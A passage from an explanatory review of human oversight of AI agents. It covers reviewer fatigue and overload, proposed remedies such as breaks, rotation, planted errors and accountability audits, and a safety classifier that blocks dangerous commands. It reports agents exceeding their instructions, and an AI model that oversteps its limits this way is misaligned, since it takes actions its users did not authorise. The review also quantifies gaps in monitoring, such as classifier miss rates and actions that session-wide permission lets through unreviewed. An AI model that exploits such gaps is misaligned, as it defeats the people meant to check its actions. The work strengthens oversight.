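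Even in a well-designed session, researchers can't separate fatigue from growing trust unless they vary something else. They could give some reviewers a long break in the middle and others none, or let some work with the AI system for a week beforehand so that their trust has settled. To isolate overload, Reid and colleagues suggest having people judge the same items once with ample time and once under the normal workload.

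### Proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks and sharing long jobs among several people. They base the breaks on Helton and Russell's 2015 experiment on interrupting a monitoring task, and the sharing on American rest rules for flight crews. Nobody appears to have tested any of the three on people reviewing AI output. Breaks would probably help if reviewers get worse over a session, but would do little for someone who never read the items closely or who has 300 to get through.

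Yu and colleagues suggest that teams rotate reviewers so that no one accumulates too many of an agent's pull requests, and recheck long runs of approvals by the same person. They did not test either idea. Rotation could do harm, because a reviewer who knows a program well may find errors that a newcomer would miss.

Smaller batches and workload limits address the queue. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum load for each reviewer, with the system slowing down or adding reviewers when it is exceeded. This is sensible if there is too much to read, and the patent evidence supports it indirectly, but the right maximum is unknown. Hiring alone won't keep up for long if output grows quickly. By Naito's formula, doubling the number of reviewers would be enough for only about 2.6 years if the workload grows by 30% a year. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend showing related actions together in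 one review, which means fewer but longer decisions. Whether people find more errors that way is also untested.

Planted checks have better support, mostly from airports. Both Reid and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues propose inserting known errors into the stream and counting how many the reviewers catch. This already works for measuring review, and Anthropic used it to discover that its testers missed six of every seven dangerous commands. It may also make reviewers more careful. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that meeting a failure sharpens attention, but that the effect may wear off after one correct result. If so, planted errors would have to be frequent, with immediate feedback, to keep a reviewer alert.

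Making reviewers accountable may also help. Bodkin and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, audits in which people must explain AI-written work to independent examiners without help from AI, and stop development if they can't. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

The most common remedy in commercial products is to ask people for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways of doing this. Granting permission for a whole session spares the user many prompts but lets more actions through unreviewed. A sandbox, which confines the agent to a sealed-off area, works only if someone has set it up correctly. *Approve What, Exactly?* adds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

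Of these remedies, only Anthropic's classifier has been compared directly with human reviewers of AI output, and it replaces them rather than helping them. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. The software developer Simon Willison points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier tests on 52 real cases of the agent exceeding its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

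A classifier could also choose which items people see. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous, and the classifier performs as it did in those earlier tests, flagging 83% of the dangerous commands and 0.4% of the harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the flagged commands would see about 12, of which 8 would be dangerous. This would be far easier than finding 10 among 1,000 and would take minutes instead of hours. But even a well-rested reviewer would miss the other two dangerous commands, because the classifier wouldn't flag them.
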